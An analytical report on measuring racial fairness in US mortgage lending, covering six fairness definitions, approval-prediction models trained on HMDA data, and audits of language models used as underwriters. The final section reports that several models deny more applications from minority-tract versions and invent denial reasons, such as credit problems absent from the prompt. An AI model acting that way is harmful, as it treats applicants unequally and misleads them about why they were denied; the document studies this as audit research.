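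In *Precision Without Labels*, Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and Shin (2025) look for such borrowers among people who applied twice for the same property and received one approval and one denial. HMDA data don't identify applicants, so they had to infer which applications came from the same person. They sorted 65.5 million applications from 2018 to 2023 into groups that matched exactly on nine traits, including census tract, race, sex, age and loan type. Within each group, they paired applications with nearly the same date, income, loan amount and credit score.

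They checked the pairs using the fact that a property can have only one first mortgage. If both applications in a pair led to a loan, they must have come from different people. Let p be the share of all applications that lead to a loan, and m the share of pairs with two loans. The share of pairs that really come from one person is then at least

1 − m/p²

With p = 0.8 and m = 0.064, for example, at least 90% of the pairs are genuine. After dropping the pairs known to be false, the researchers had 314,344 left and estimated that 92.3% were genuine.

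These pairs contain less than 1% of the applications, although about 22% of applicants apply for more than one mortgage, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *What About the Close Calls*. The two applications in a pair also differ slightly. Compared with people whose first application succeeded, those whose first application failed tended to report a higher income and request a smaller loan on the second. Some of them may have become safer borrowers rather than found a more lenient lender.

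### The six definitions and their results

As before, D = 1 means approval and Y = 1 means repayment. B and W stand for Black and White applicants. Each measure is zero when its definition holds and positive when the outcome is worse for Black applicants.

**Statistical parity** is measured here by the gap in denial rates:

P(D = 0 | B) − P(D = 0 | W)

The gap is positive in every state. Nationally, it changed little until 2016 and then narrowed. The Black approval rate has recently stayed above 80% of the White rate, the threshold that federal employment guidelines use as a rule of thumb for adverse impact.

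**Predictive parity** requires equal default rates among approved borrowers:

P(Y = 0 | D = 1, B) − P(Y = 0 | D = 1, W)

This gap is also positive in every state, and nationally it ranged from 2 to 13 percentage points depending on the year. Elzayn and colleagues treat it as a worse outcome for Black borrowers, who bear the costs of default more often. Under Becker's test, however, the same gap suggests a more lenient standard for Black applicants.

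**The marginal outcome test** requires equal default rates among borrowers near the cut-off. If M is the set of people who had one approval and one denial and then took out a loan, the measure is

P(Y = 0 | M, W) − P(Y = 0 | M, B)

The result is negative nationally and in all but one of the 29 states shown, because marginal Black borrowers default more often than marginal White borrowers. Taken at face value, this means lenders are slightly more lenient towards Black applicants.

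**Equalized odds** has two parts, both measured among people who applied more than once and took out a loan (C). Equality of opportunity compares borrowers who repaid, and equality of goodwill compares those who defaulted:

P(denied at least once | Y = 1, C, B) − P(denied at least once | Y = 1, C, W)

P(always approved | Y = 0, C, W) − P(always approved | Y = 0, C, B)

Among borrowers who repaid, Black applicants were 6 percentage points more likely to have been denied at least once, which suggests unfairness against them. About 15% of defaulters in each group had been approved every time they applied, so equality of goodwill roughly holds.

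The 6-point figure is uncertain. *Measuring Fairness in the US Mortgage Market* (Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, put the gap at 17.4 points. The sample is also unusual, since about 85% of its defaulters had at least one denial. People with an approval have little reason to apply again unless they are comparing offers. If White borrowers compare offers more often, they will have more double approvals even if lenders treat everyone equally. But the measure also leaves out creditworthy people whom every lender turned down, which could hide unfairness to Black applicants.

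**Conditional statistical parity** requires equal denial rates for applicants with the same characteristics x:

P(D = 0 | X = x, B) − P(D = 0 | X = x, W)

This is the adjusted gap that regressions estimate. It is positive in every version that Elzayn and colleagues tried, which points to unfairness against Black applicants. But the largest estimate is more than six times the smallest.

**Representativeness** compares the people whom lenders approved with an equal number of applicants who had the lowest predicted risk. If R is predicted risk and c is the cut-off that produces the right number, the measure is

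P(B | R < c) − P(B | D = 1)

Suppose lenders approve 1,000 people, 100 of them Black, and the 1,000 applicants with the lowest predicted risk include 90 Black people. The value is then 9% minus 10%, or −1 percentage point. The actual result is also slightly negative, which means Black applicants are over-represented among approvals relative to their predicted risk. But the risk model was trained only on approved loans, so its predictions for denied applicants are extrapolations.

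### Why the definitions conflict

Even a lender that looks only at default risk will violate most of these definitions. In an appendix, Elzayn and colleagues give an example that works out as follows for 360 applicants per group. Group A has 120 applicants with no risk of default and 240 with a risk of one in three. Group B has 60 with no risk, 180 with a risk of one in three, and 120 with a risk of two in three. The lender approves everyone with no risk, half of those with a risk of one in three, and nobody with a risk of two in three.

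| Result | Group A (%) | Group B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 67 | 42 |
| Approved borrowers who default | 17 | 20 |
| Marginal borrowers who default | 33 | 33 |
| Applicants denied, among those who would repay | 29 | 45 |
| Applicants approved, among those who would default | 50 | 21 |

Only the marginal outcome test holds. (The paper gives one in seven, or 14%, for Group A's denials among those who would repay, but its own inputs give two in seven.)

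Conditional statistical parity and representativeness can also fail because of factors missing from the data, as in the regressions. In the same example, a researcher who saw only one of the lender's two characteristics would find denial rates of 50% in Group A and 75% in Group B among applicants who looked identical.

The conflict between the other definitions would remain even with perfect data. Let p be the share of a group's applicants who would default, t the share of good applicants whom the lender approves, and f the share of future defaulters whom it approves. The default rate among approved borrowers is

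fp / (fp + t(1 − p))

Suppose a lender satisfies equalized odds, with t = 90% and f = 50% for both groups. If p is 10% in one group and 20% in the other, the default rates among approved borrowers are 5.8% and 12.2%, and the approval rates are 86% and 82%, so predictive parity and statistical parity both fail. A lender that approves some good applicants can satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity only if the groups have the same p or it never approves anyone who will default. Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and Shin's slides on the study, *Measuring Fairness in the US mortgage market*, cite a related theorem by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2017), who proved that three similar conditions on risk scores are incompatible except in special cases.

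The real data don't fit a lender with a single risk cut-off either. Such a lender would satisfy the marginal outcome test, but the test fails in the data. The lender would also generally violate equality of goodwill, which roughly holds in the data. The failure of the marginal outcome test is stronger evidence, since equality of goodwill can hold by coincidence.

### Why marginal Black borrowers default more often

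One possible explanation is that lenders or public programmes have deliberately tried to approve more minority borrowers. Another is that lenders' predictions underestimate risk for Black applicants. Elzayn and colleagues found that Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers at every credit score. A machine learning model that used many more financial variables, but not race, had much the same error.

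A lender that uses such a model and applies the same cut-off to all applicants will fail the marginal outcome test. To pass, it would have to set a stricter cut-off for Black applicants, which is disparate treatment. *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* defines racial bias as a departure from accurate prediction, where the prediction may take race into account. This definition is coherent in economics, but US law forbids lenders to use race to make their predictions more accurate.

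The test may also fail because lenders have different cut-offs. Suppose one lender accepts applicants with up to a 5% risk of default and another accepts up to 10%. An applicant whose risk is between those limits can get one approval and one denial. If half of Group A's applicants in this range have a 6% risk and half have a 9% risk, they default 7.5% of the time. If a quarter of Group B's have a 6% risk and three-quarters have a 9% risk, they default 8.25% of the time. The default rates differ even though both groups face the same two lenders and the same limits, so this is the same problem with averages on a smaller scale.

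The negative result is therefore weak evidence that lenders favour Black applicants. But it counts against the claim that lenders generally hold Black applicants to a much stricter standard of default risk, because a stricter standard should lower the default rate of marginal Black borrowers.

### Whether the ranking of places survives

The Mortgage Fairness Explorer shows the six measures by state and year. The working paper compares 40 states using pooled data from 2018 to 2021, and uses equality of opportunity in place of both parts of equalized odds. States with a large racial gap in denials also tend to have a large gap in defaults (correlation 0.66). But the denial gap is negatively correlated with the marginal outcome test (−0.41) and representativeness (−0.58), so a state that looks bad on the first measure tends to look better on the other two. No state is in the top ten on all six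 measures or in the bottom ten on all six.

Some comparisons hold under all six definitions. California has lower values than Kansas, Missouri, Nebraska and Oklahoma on every measure, and Missouri does worse than ten states on every measure. If the measures were unrelated and the rankings random, one state would do better than another on all six once in 64 comparisons, so a typical state would do worse than fewer than one of the other 39 on all six. The measures are correlated, so this benchmark is rough, but ten is far above it. When Elzayn and colleagues averaged the ranks, the best six states were all in the West, and eight of the nine Midwestern states were in the bottom 15.

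A low denial rate doesn't imply a small racial gap. Nebraska had one of the lowest denial rates in the country in 2023, yet it did worse than California on all of these measures for 2018 to 2021.

A lower value also doesn't always mean closer to equality, because the measures can be negative. A state where marginal Black borrowers default far more often than White ones apparently ranks as fairer than a state where both groups default equally often. Some state figures are very noisy because the minimum sample is five people. With five borrowers, one default changes the rate by 20 percentage points.

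The definitions can give conflicting results across years as well as places. The national gap in denial rates narrowed after 2016, so the market was becoming fairer by statistical parity. But the gap in default rates widened sharply around the 2020 pandemic, which made the market less fair by predictive parity.

### Objections to default as the yardstick

The widening gap in 2020 shows one problem with judging lenders by defaults. A lender that approved a mortgage in 2019 could not have known that a pandemic would put the borrower out of work. If Black workers are more likely to lose their jobs in a recession, their default rate will rise more, even when lenders assessed every application fairly.

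Loan terms can also cause defaults. On a 30-year loan of $250,000, the monthly payment is about $1,499 at 6% interest and $1,663 at 7%. If a lender charges Black borrowers the higher rate without good reason, more of them will fall behind. Under the outcome test, the defaults caused by overcharging would look like evidence of lenient approval. Overcharging would also violate the assumption that a borrower's risk is the same at every lender. Elzayn and colleagues don't study pricing, so their results can't rule out overcharging.

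Defaults also differ in how much they cost the lender. A borrower who misses three payments and then catches up costs much less than one whose house sells in foreclosure for less than the debt, but the study counts both as defaults. The study also misses a borrower who stops paying in the third year. Elzayn and colleagues acknowledge that equating creditworthiness with default risk may be wrong if a loan's profitability depends on other things. A lender that cares about profit might reasonably approve a riskier borrower with a large down payment and deny a safer one with a small down payment, so even a fair lender's marginal borrowers could have different default rates.

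## Prediction models trained on mortgage records

Most computer scientists who train models on HMDA data have no repayment records like those Elzayn and colleagues used, so their models predict what a lender would do with an application, not whether the borrower would repay.

### From loan register to training data

Researchers choose a year, a place and a kind of loan, and label approved applications 1 and denied ones 0. They then train a classifier, a program that estimates each application's chance of approval from the other fields. Most researchers leave race out of these inputs. They typically hold back 20% to 30% of the applications from training and use them to compare the model's predictions or errors across racial groups.

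When the label is the lender's decision, a model makes an error whenever it disagrees with the lender. Suppose lenders denied ten Black applicants who would have repaid. A model that approves all ten makes ten errors, while a model that denies them makes none. A more accurate model therefore copies the lenders more closely, including any discrimination. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, note that their label records approval and not repayment. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, assume that all approved borrowers repay and that all denied applicants would have defaulted. But in Elzayn and colleagues' data, some approved borrowers default.

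*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) links HMDA data to Freddie Mac's loan records and uses default as the label. The label reflects actual repayment but is available only for loans that lenders made and Freddie Mac acquired, so the training data contain no denied applicants.

### Fields that give away the decision

Some HMDA fields are filled in only for approved applications, such as the interest rate, or only for denied ones, such as the reason for denial. A model that takes the interest rate as an input can classify nearly every application by whether that field is blank, a problem machine learning researchers call leakage. Dropping incomplete rows doesn't solve it, because that deletes every denial. Rathod, Chande and Nagda (2026), in *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning*, left out the interest rate for this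 reason.

Leakage can also make a model look fair. A model that reproduces every lending decision has no errors for any racial group, so it satisfies equalized odds even if the lenders discriminated. Its gap in approval rates is the same as the lenders' gap.

Unusually high accuracy is a warning sign of leakage. A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen approved application a higher score than a randomly chosen denied one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and leakage would push it close to 1. The approval models in *Counterfactual Fairness in Mortgage Lending via Matching and Randomization* (Ghoba and Colaner, 2021) reach at most 0.78, which suggests no serious leakage.

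A subtler risk arises when a researcher counts withdrawn and incomplete applications as "not approved". A missing debt-to-income ratio may then reveal the label, because the lender may not have calculated one before the application ended.

### Several tasks under one name

What researchers often call "the HMDA dataset" varies between papers in size, population and approval rate. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) released a cleaned version of the 2007–2017 data with *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, along with software to make it easier to use. Their file for New York in 2017 has 244,107 applications. Atif and Giudici (2026) have 446,902 for the same state and year in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*. *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (2025) has 399,354 for New York and Texas together, less than half of Cooper and colleagues'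 total for the two states.

| Study | Applications included | Number | Approved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghoba and Colaner | US home purchases, 2019, Black and non-Hispanic White applicants | 3,186,974 | 88.3 |
| Atif and Giudici | New York, 2017, two racial groups | 446,902 | 81.6 |
| Rathod and colleagues | Chicago area, 2023, loans made and denials only | 103,481 | 76.1 |
| Leininger and colleagues | Wisconsin, 2022, Black and non-Hispanic White applicants | 83,808 | 66.8 |

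A program that approved everyone would be 88.3% accurate on the first dataset and 66.8% accurate on the last. An accuracy of 80% would therefore be worse than approving everyone on the first dataset, but about 13 percentage points better on the last.

*Privilege Scores* (2025) also uses Wisconsin's 2022 data, but its approval rate for White applicants is 83.7%, compared with 67.9% in Leininger and colleagues' version. Both studies reduce HMDA's eight outcomes to "approved" and "not approved". A likely explanation for the difference is that Leininger and colleagues counted withdrawn and incomplete applications as not approved, while *Privilege Scores* left them out. This would account for the gap if about a fifth of applications fell into those categories, which is a realistic share. If so, a model trained on Leininger and colleagues' version would partly be learning to predict which applicants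 withdraw or don't complete their applications.

The choice of place matters as much. *Privilege Scores* reports that White applicants' approval rate exceeds other applicants' by 24 percentage points in Louisiana, 10 in Wisconsin and 4 in New York County (Manhattan). A method that closes the gap in Manhattan may not close it in Louisiana.

In another variation, Samad and colleagues count purchased loans as approvals. If a lender approves 80 of 100 applications and buys 30 loans from other lenders, its apparent approval rate rises from 80% to 85%. A loan can also appear twice, once in the register of the lender that made it and once in the register of the lender that bought it.

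### The search for a less discriminatory model

In a disparate-impact case about a lending model, the less discriminatory alternative may be another model that predicts about as well but harms minority applicants less. Samad and colleagues, most of whom work at the National Fair Housing Alliance, want lenders to search for such models. In a 2024 report that they cite, the CFPB said fair lending tests should include such searches. Under the CFPB's 2026 rule, ECOA does not recognise disparate impact, so the federal case for a duty to search now depends mainly on the Fair Housing Act.

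Most searches adjust the settings of one type of model. Samad and colleagues instead compared five types, repeating a 2021 study by Lee and Floridi with newer data (2021 instead of 2011). In their simulation, a single lender has $1 billion, ranks applicants by predicted risk and lends to the safest until the money runs out. The table gives the differences between White and Black applicants in three measures, in percentage points:

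| Model | True positive rate | False positive rate | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6 | 10 | 18 |
| Nearest neighbours | 5 | 4 | 19 |
| Decision tree | 11 | 17 | 14 |
| Naive Bayes | 14 | 5 | 18 |
| Random forest | 24 | 43 | 3 |

The random forest, which combines many decision trees, does worst on the first two measures and best on the third. The paper defines equalized odds as the average of the first two measures, but the values in its equalized odds column are the same as those in the first column.

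Samad and colleagues report that the random forest's false positive rate is 43 percentage points lower for White applicants, and they interpret this as a disadvantage for White applicants. They also note that the same model denies many Black applicants. But the paper defines a positive prediction as a denial. If the calculations follow that definition, a false positive is an applicant whom the lenders approved but the model would deny. The lower rate then favours White applicants, which is consistent with the model's many denials of Black applicants.

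The random forest without race gave the highest expected loan value but also a higher denial rate for Black applicants. Naive Bayes with race gave the lowest Black denial rate, but naive Bayes was the least accurate model type when the models excluded race, so choosing it involves a trade-off. A lender couldn't safely adopt the version with race, because using race as an input is disparate treatment.

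The financial side of the comparison is weak too. The expected value of a loan should be

P × R − (1 − P) × L

where P is the probability of repayment, R is the amount repaid and L is the loss after a default. Samad and colleagues use the model's accuracy as P and drop the second term. With an accuracy of 67%, roughly what the random forest achieved, the missing term for a $1 billion portfolio would be $330 million if the lender recovered nothing from defaults. That accuracy is itself lower than a lender would get by approving everyone in most HMDA files, unless the sample contained unusually many denials.

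The label also hinders the search, because a model that approves Black applicants whom lenders wrongly denied is scored as less accurate. A lender could then reject it as a worse predictor.

### Predictions that depend on the sample

Cooper and colleagues had already shown a risk in comparing individual models: a model's decision about an applicant can depend on which records happened to be in the training data. They trained 101 models of the same type on random resamples of one dataset and checked how often they agreed. If B₁ of the B models approve an applicant and B₀ deny, the chance that two randomly chosen models agree is

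1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

If 51 models approve and 50 deny, the result is about 0.495, so the decision is close to a coin toss. If 90 approve and 11 deny, it is 0.80.

Cooper and colleagues proposed taking a majority vote of the models and making no prediction when agreement is below a chosen level. They set the level at 0.75, which means making no prediction if at least 15 of the 101 models disagree with the majority. A person could decide those cases.

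For New York in 2017, random forests had false negative rates (the share of actual positives that a model misses) of 10.1% for Hispanic applicants and 9.4% for others. Voting with abstention reduced the rates to 3.3% and 2.2%, but the gap between the groups grew from 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points. A variant that abstained less often had a gap of 2.2 points.

Cooper and colleagues found nearly equal error rates between groups in most of the standard fairness datasets once they accounted for this instability. They concluded that much of the unfairness reported in earlier research came from testing only a few models. This is a strong reason to distrust a "less discriminatory" model chosen after a handful of training runs. Equal error rates mean only that the models predict lenders' decisions about equally well for each group, so they aren't evidence that mortgage lending is fair.

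### Changing the data before training

Leininger and colleagues try to remove racial disparities from the data. They imagine a world in which race has no effect on anyone's finances or on the lender's decision, then adjust Black applicants' records to fit it. For example, a loan amount at the 60th percentile among Black applicants becomes roughly the amount at the 60th percentile among comparable White applicants. They tested two versions of this method on the Wisconsin data, using only loan amount, loan purpose, debt ratio, age and sex as inputs.

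| Similarity between groups (1 = equal) | Original data | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rates | 0.809 | 0.989 | 0.994 |
| False positive rates | 0.840 | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| False negative rates | 0.823 | 0.989 | 0.990 |
| Predictive parity | 0.891 | 0.990 | 0.975 |
| AUC (not a fairness measure) | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.713 |

All the fairness measures improve with almost no drop in AUC. Such measures usually conflict, but they don't here because the method changes the outcomes as well as the inputs. It raises the Black approval rate in the data from 48.6% to about 67.9%, the same as the White rate, which turns about 840 denials into approvals among around 4,360 Black applicants. The AUC then measures how well the model predicts the edited outcomes. It also changes little because Black applicants make up only 5.2% of the data.

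The method is appropriate if past or present discrimination causes the whole gap, as Leininger and colleagues assume for this exercise. They acknowledge that someone might instead accept some differences as legitimate and adjust for the rest, a choice the data can't determine.

Ghoba and Colaner instead compared Black applicants with real White applicants. They matched 339,849 of the 362,652 Black applications in their data to a White application with the same sex, state and loan type and similar finances, then measured how far a model's predicted approval probabilities differed within each pair. With race as an input, the average difference was 3.7 percentage points for a random forest and 7.7 for a neural network. Removing race cut these differences to 0.4 and 2.2 points. Training on the matched data, or randomly swapping the outcomes within pairs, brought no further improvement.

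The drop results largely from the test's design, because any model that can't use race will give almost the same prediction to two applicants with almost the same inputs. The pairs are also less alike than they sound, because Ghoba and Colaner matched finances by bracket. One income bracket runs from $53,000 to $107,000, and one debt bracket runs from 40% to 45%, which straddles the 43% limit used in earlier examples. Ghoba and Colaner attribute the remaining gap in real approvals within the pairs to race alone, which they can't establish without credit scores.

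### Comparing the largest errors

Most fairness measures convert predicted probabilities into yes-or-no predictions before comparing groups, but Atif and Giudici use the probabilities themselves. If a model gives an application a 30% chance of denial, its error is 0.3 if the lender approved the application and 0.7 if the lender denied it. They rank all the errors and test whether each racial group's errors are spread through the ranking as they would be if race were assigned at random.

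Four models trained on the New York data without race all failed this test, with p-values of 0.0005, the lowest possible with the test's 2,000 random reshufflings. This is strong evidence that the errors differ between groups, but not that the models are unfair. A model can be as accurate as the data allow and still fail. If a group has a denial risk of p and the model predicts exactly p for everyone in it, the average error is 2p(1 − p). That is 0.18 for a group with a 10% risk and 0.42 for one with a 30% risk.

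The paper also proposes a fairness score from 0 to 1, where higher means fairer, but its simulation shows that when one group is much larger, the score can rise as predictions become less fair. When Atif and Giudici deliberately made predictions less reliable for a 10% minority, the score for logistic regression rose from 0.59 to 0.72. The minority's share of the New York data is 9.4%, so the same problem is likely there.

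This undermines one of the main findings. Atif and Giudici removed the inputs one at a time and concluded that dropping loan purpose made all four models fairer, because the score rose. Their test statistic, which corrects for group size, moved in the opposite direction (a higher value means a larger disparity):

| Model | All inputs | Without loan purpose | Without tract minority share |
|---|---|---|---|
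| Logistic regression | 78.6 | 137.4 | 64.5 |
| Random forest | 19.4 | 40.9 | 12.5 |
| Gradient boosting | 72.7 | 93.6 | 67.7 |
| Neural network | 70.3 | 90.0 | 71.8 |

By this statistic, removing loan purpose from the inputs increased the disparity in all four models, while removing the minority share of the tract's residents reduced it in three. The statistic depends on the overall pattern of errors, so small changes may mean little.

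### Grouping applicants by their finances

Rathod and colleagues looked for racial gaps in Chicago without training a model to predict approval. They first sorted incomes into five equally large bins, a common way to simplify data. Because Black applicants had lower incomes on average, a racial group's share of a bin differed from its overall share by as much as 9.6 percentage points. An algorithm designed to limit this imbalance could reduce it only to 8 points, and made the bins very unequal in size.

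They then searched for combinations of traits that often went with denial. The main trait was a high debt-to-income ratio. Lenders denied 67% of applicants who had one, compared with 24% of all applicants. Race could not have appeared in the denial rules because the search ignored combinations found in fewer than 10% of applications, and denied applications from Black applicants made up only about 6%.

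Rathod and colleagues divided the applicants into five clusters by income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio. Within each cluster, they flagged any group whose approval rate was below 80% of the reference group's. They call this threshold part of fair lending law, although it comes from employment guidelines. They flagged 10 of 45 comparisons. All 10 involved race, but five of the flagged groups had fewer than 65 people.

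The threshold also gives odd results when approval rates are very low or very high:

| Cluster | White denial rate (%) | Black denial rate (%) | Ratio of approval rates | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily indebted applicants | 76.8 | 84.9 | 0.65 | Yes |
| Applicants with low loan-to-value ratios | 20.3 | 44.8 | 0.69 | Yes |
| Upper-middle incomes | 9.0 | 25.0 | 0.82 | No |

The gap in the last row is twice the gap in the first in percentage points, yet only the first is flagged. The 24-point gap in the middle row deserves investigation, but applicants in the same cluster may not be comparable. The cluster has 15,680 applicants, whose debts and incomes vary widely, and the clustering ignored loan purpose and credit scores.

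### Inferring race from an address

Mortgage applicants usually report their race, but car and credit card lenders are generally not allowed to ask for it. Auditors of those lenders have to infer race, often from surnames and addresses. The CFPB used such estimates in a case that led to a car lender paying $98 million, and critics said the estimates exaggerated the racial disparity. HMDA data include both race and location, so researchers can use them to check how accurate this kind of inference is.

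*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) compared two methods of inferring race, using about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. Both methods relied on the census tract alone because the public file has no names. The threshold method assigns everyone in a tract to a racial group if that group's share of residents is high enough. The weighted method counts each applicant as a fraction of each racial group, in proportion to the group's share of the tract's population.

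Suppose two neighbourhoods have 100 applicants each. The first is 70% White and 30% Black, and the second is the reverse.

| | White applicants approved (%) | Black applicants approved (%) | All approved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly White neighbourhood | 90 | 80 | 87 |
| Mostly Black neighbourhood | 60 | 50 | 53 |

The true approval rates are 81% for White applicants and 59% for Black applicants, a gap of 22 points. The threshold method gives a gap of 34 points because it counts everyone in the first neighbourhood as White and everyone in the second as Black. The weighted method gives a gap of only about 14 points because it can't account for White applicants being approved more often than Black applicants in the same neighbourhood.

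Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data. The threshold method overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, mainly because Black and Hispanic applicants had lower approval rates in tracts where their own group predominated. The weighted method understated the gaps, which implies that White applicants tended to have higher approval rates than minority applicants in the same tracts.

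Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made the overstatement worse and left 63% of applicants unclassified, up from 6.5%. A lower threshold gave a smaller error only because two larger errors partly cancelled out. A follow-up, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019), shows that proxies alone generally can't determine the true disparity. Some recent papers still use tract composition as a proxy for race, including *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), which tests language models as underwriters.

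### Training with and without location

Removing race from a model but keeping the tract's minority share can create redlining where there was none. Lender A, from the earlier example, denied 10% of White applicants and 20% of Black applicants in both neighbourhoods. A model trained on its decisions with neighbourhood but not race as an input would assign every applicant a denial risk of 11% in the White neighbourhood and 19% in the Black one, just as Lender B did. The risk for White applicants in the Black neighbourhood would nearly double, from 10% to 19%.

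Researchers could test for this by training the same model once with all location fields and once with none, then comparing its predictions in minority neighbourhoods. None of the studies discussed here does so. Atif and Giudici come closest, but they remove one tract field at a time, so the other five, such as relative income and the number of owner-occupied homes, can partly replace it. Leininger and colleagues use no location fields, so they have no second model to compare.

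None of these studies trains a model in one state and audits it in another. Such a test could show how much of a state's racial gap comes from its applicants' recorded finances. In *Privilege Scores*, Louisiana's gap is 24 points. If a model trained on Wisconsin's decisions predicted a gap of 15 points for Louisiana's applicants, the other 9 points would have to come from stricter or less equal treatment in Louisiana, or from financial differences that the public file leaves out.

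## Language models shown the same application in two neighbourhoods

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text that responds to written instructions, known as a prompt. An auditor can rerun a model's decisions, which isn't possible with a bank's past decisions. The auditor gives the model counterfactual pairs of applications, which differ only in the neighbourhood. *Hidden in the Reasons*, which Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington published in November 2026, runs this test on four models using thousands of real mortgage applications. Its results don't show how lenders respond to a neighbourhood.

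### Building the pairs

Agarwal and colleagues started with 2023 HMDA records from California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas. They selected conventional home purchase applications that lenders had denied, for homes in tracts that were at least 50% Black, 50% Hispanic or 30% Asian. For each application, they looked for tracts in the same metropolitan area that were at least 70% White and less than 20% Hispanic. They chose the one whose income, relative to the metropolitan area, was closest to that of the original tract, and dropped the application if the difference was more than 10%. This left 8,373 pairs.

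One version in each pair describes the application as the lender received it. The other changes two lines to give the White tract's income relative to the metropolitan area and the minority share of its residents. The applicant's income, the loan amount, the debt-to-income and loan-to-value ratios, and the loan's type and purpose stay the same. The model's task is to approve or deny the application and, for a denial, to choose from HMDA's nine standard reasons.

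The researchers tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral AI's Mistral-7B, and Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a version of Meta's model trained further on financial text. All four are small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The researchers gave each model both versions of each application under four sets of instructions, which produced 267,936 responses.

### Testing for a difference within pairs

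The largest gap was for Hispanic tracts in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the minority-tract versions and 34.0% of the White-tract versions. With 373 pairs, that is about 204 denials against 127. The two sets of decisions concern the same applicants, so a test for independent samples would be wrong. McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the two decisions differ. The paper gives the total denials but not how they overlap, so the split in this table is invented to fit the totals:

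| | White version denied | White version approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority version denied | 119 | 85 | 204 |
| Minority version approved | 8 | 161 | 169 |
| Total | 127 | 246 | 373 |

If the neighbourhood made no difference, the 93 pairs with different decisions would split about evenly. With b = 85 and c = 8, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 77² / 93 ≈ 64

which is far above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. The result doesn't depend on the invented split. The difference b − c is 77 whatever the overlap, and even if the model never denied both versions of an application, the statistic would be 77²/331, or about 18.

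Agarwal and colleagues ran this test for each of the 15 combinations of state and minority group, and corrected for the number of tests:

| Model | Average gap (points) | Combinations with a significant gap | Largest significant gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 15 | 20.6 (Hispanic tracts, New York) |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 13 | 13.6 (Black tracts, California) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 11 | 6.2 (Black tracts, New York) |
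| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | 2 | 2.3 (Black tracts, Illinois) |

The averages give each combination equal weight, although the number of pairs per combination ranges from 44 to 1,690. Weighting every pair equally lowers the gap for Llama-3.1-8B to about 10.4 points. The four models were given the same applications, so the difference between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B must come from the models. A lender therefore can't rely on an audit of a model other than the one it uses.

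### What the models may be responding to

The prompt explicitly gives the tract's minority share, although Agarwal and colleagues describe the neighbourhood as a proxy for race. The experiment therefore tests directly for redlining, because the model is given the neighbourhood's racial composition, which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to use. Three of the four models deny more applications when the minority share is high. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would infer the minority share from an address. A lender would have no good reason to include that figure in a prompt, and leaving it out would remove this particular risk.

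Tract income, which can differ by up to 10% between the versions, may also explain part of the gap. If the White tracts are usually slightly richer, a model that responds only to income would produce a gap in the same direction. Showing each application in four versions, with each line changed separately and then both together, would separate the two effects. A simpler check would be to pair two White tracts with slightly different incomes.

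The prompts also lacked credit scores, savings and employment histories, as the public HMDA file does. The researchers acknowledge that this may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood.

Finally, lenders had denied all of these applications. Many were probably borderline cases, where a small influence can most easily change the decision. Suppose applications like these make up 8% of the total and the model treats the other 92% equally. A gap of 20.6 points among the 8% would then be 1.6 points among all applicants. The real figure could be higher, since the study doesn't test applications that lenders approved.

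### Different reasons for the same denial

Mistral-7B would pass an audit of denial rates in most places, but the reasons it gave for denials differed between the two neighbourhoods. In New York's Hispanic tracts, it denied 20.9% of applications in both versions. For applications it denied both times, it gave an average of 3.5 reasons in the minority-tract version and 2.6 in the White-tract version. It cited "Other" in 51.3% of the minority-tract denials and 7.7% of the White-tract denials.

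The other models showed different patterns. Llama-3.1-8B cited collateral significantly more often for minority tracts in 13 of the 15 combinations, although the loan-to-value ratio was the same in both versions of the application. In Georgia, Llama-Open-Finance-8B cited credit history in 52.6% of denials for Black tracts and 45.9% of denials for White tracts. The prompt contains no credit history, so the model made up credit problems for both groups.

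The required format has the model give its decision before its reasons, so these reasons aren't evidence of how it reached the decision. They matter because a lender might pass them on to the applicant. Federal rules require a lender's stated reasons to be specific and to be the main ones. An applicant who learns that the problem was debt can pay some off or dispute the figure, but one who is told only "Other" doesn't know what to fix.

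Agarwal and colleagues also compared the models' reasons with those the real lenders reported. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of reasons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If a lender cites only debt and a model cites debt, collateral and "Other", the similarity is 1/3. Average similarity ranged from 0.21 to 0.40, which is poor agreement. For three models, it averaged 0.008 to 0.023 lower for the minority-tract version. The researchers conclude that the models mostly added reasons the lenders hadn't given. That is probably right, but the drop isn't separate evidence of unequal treatment, because any wrong addition to a list lowers its similarity.

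### When the prompt names the applicant's race

Earlier studies mostly varied the applicant rather than the neighbourhood. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 real applications from the 2022 HMDA file and varied the credit score (three values) and the applicant's labelled race (Black or White) in each. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants, about the same effect as lowering a White applicant's credit score by 120 points. It also recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants.

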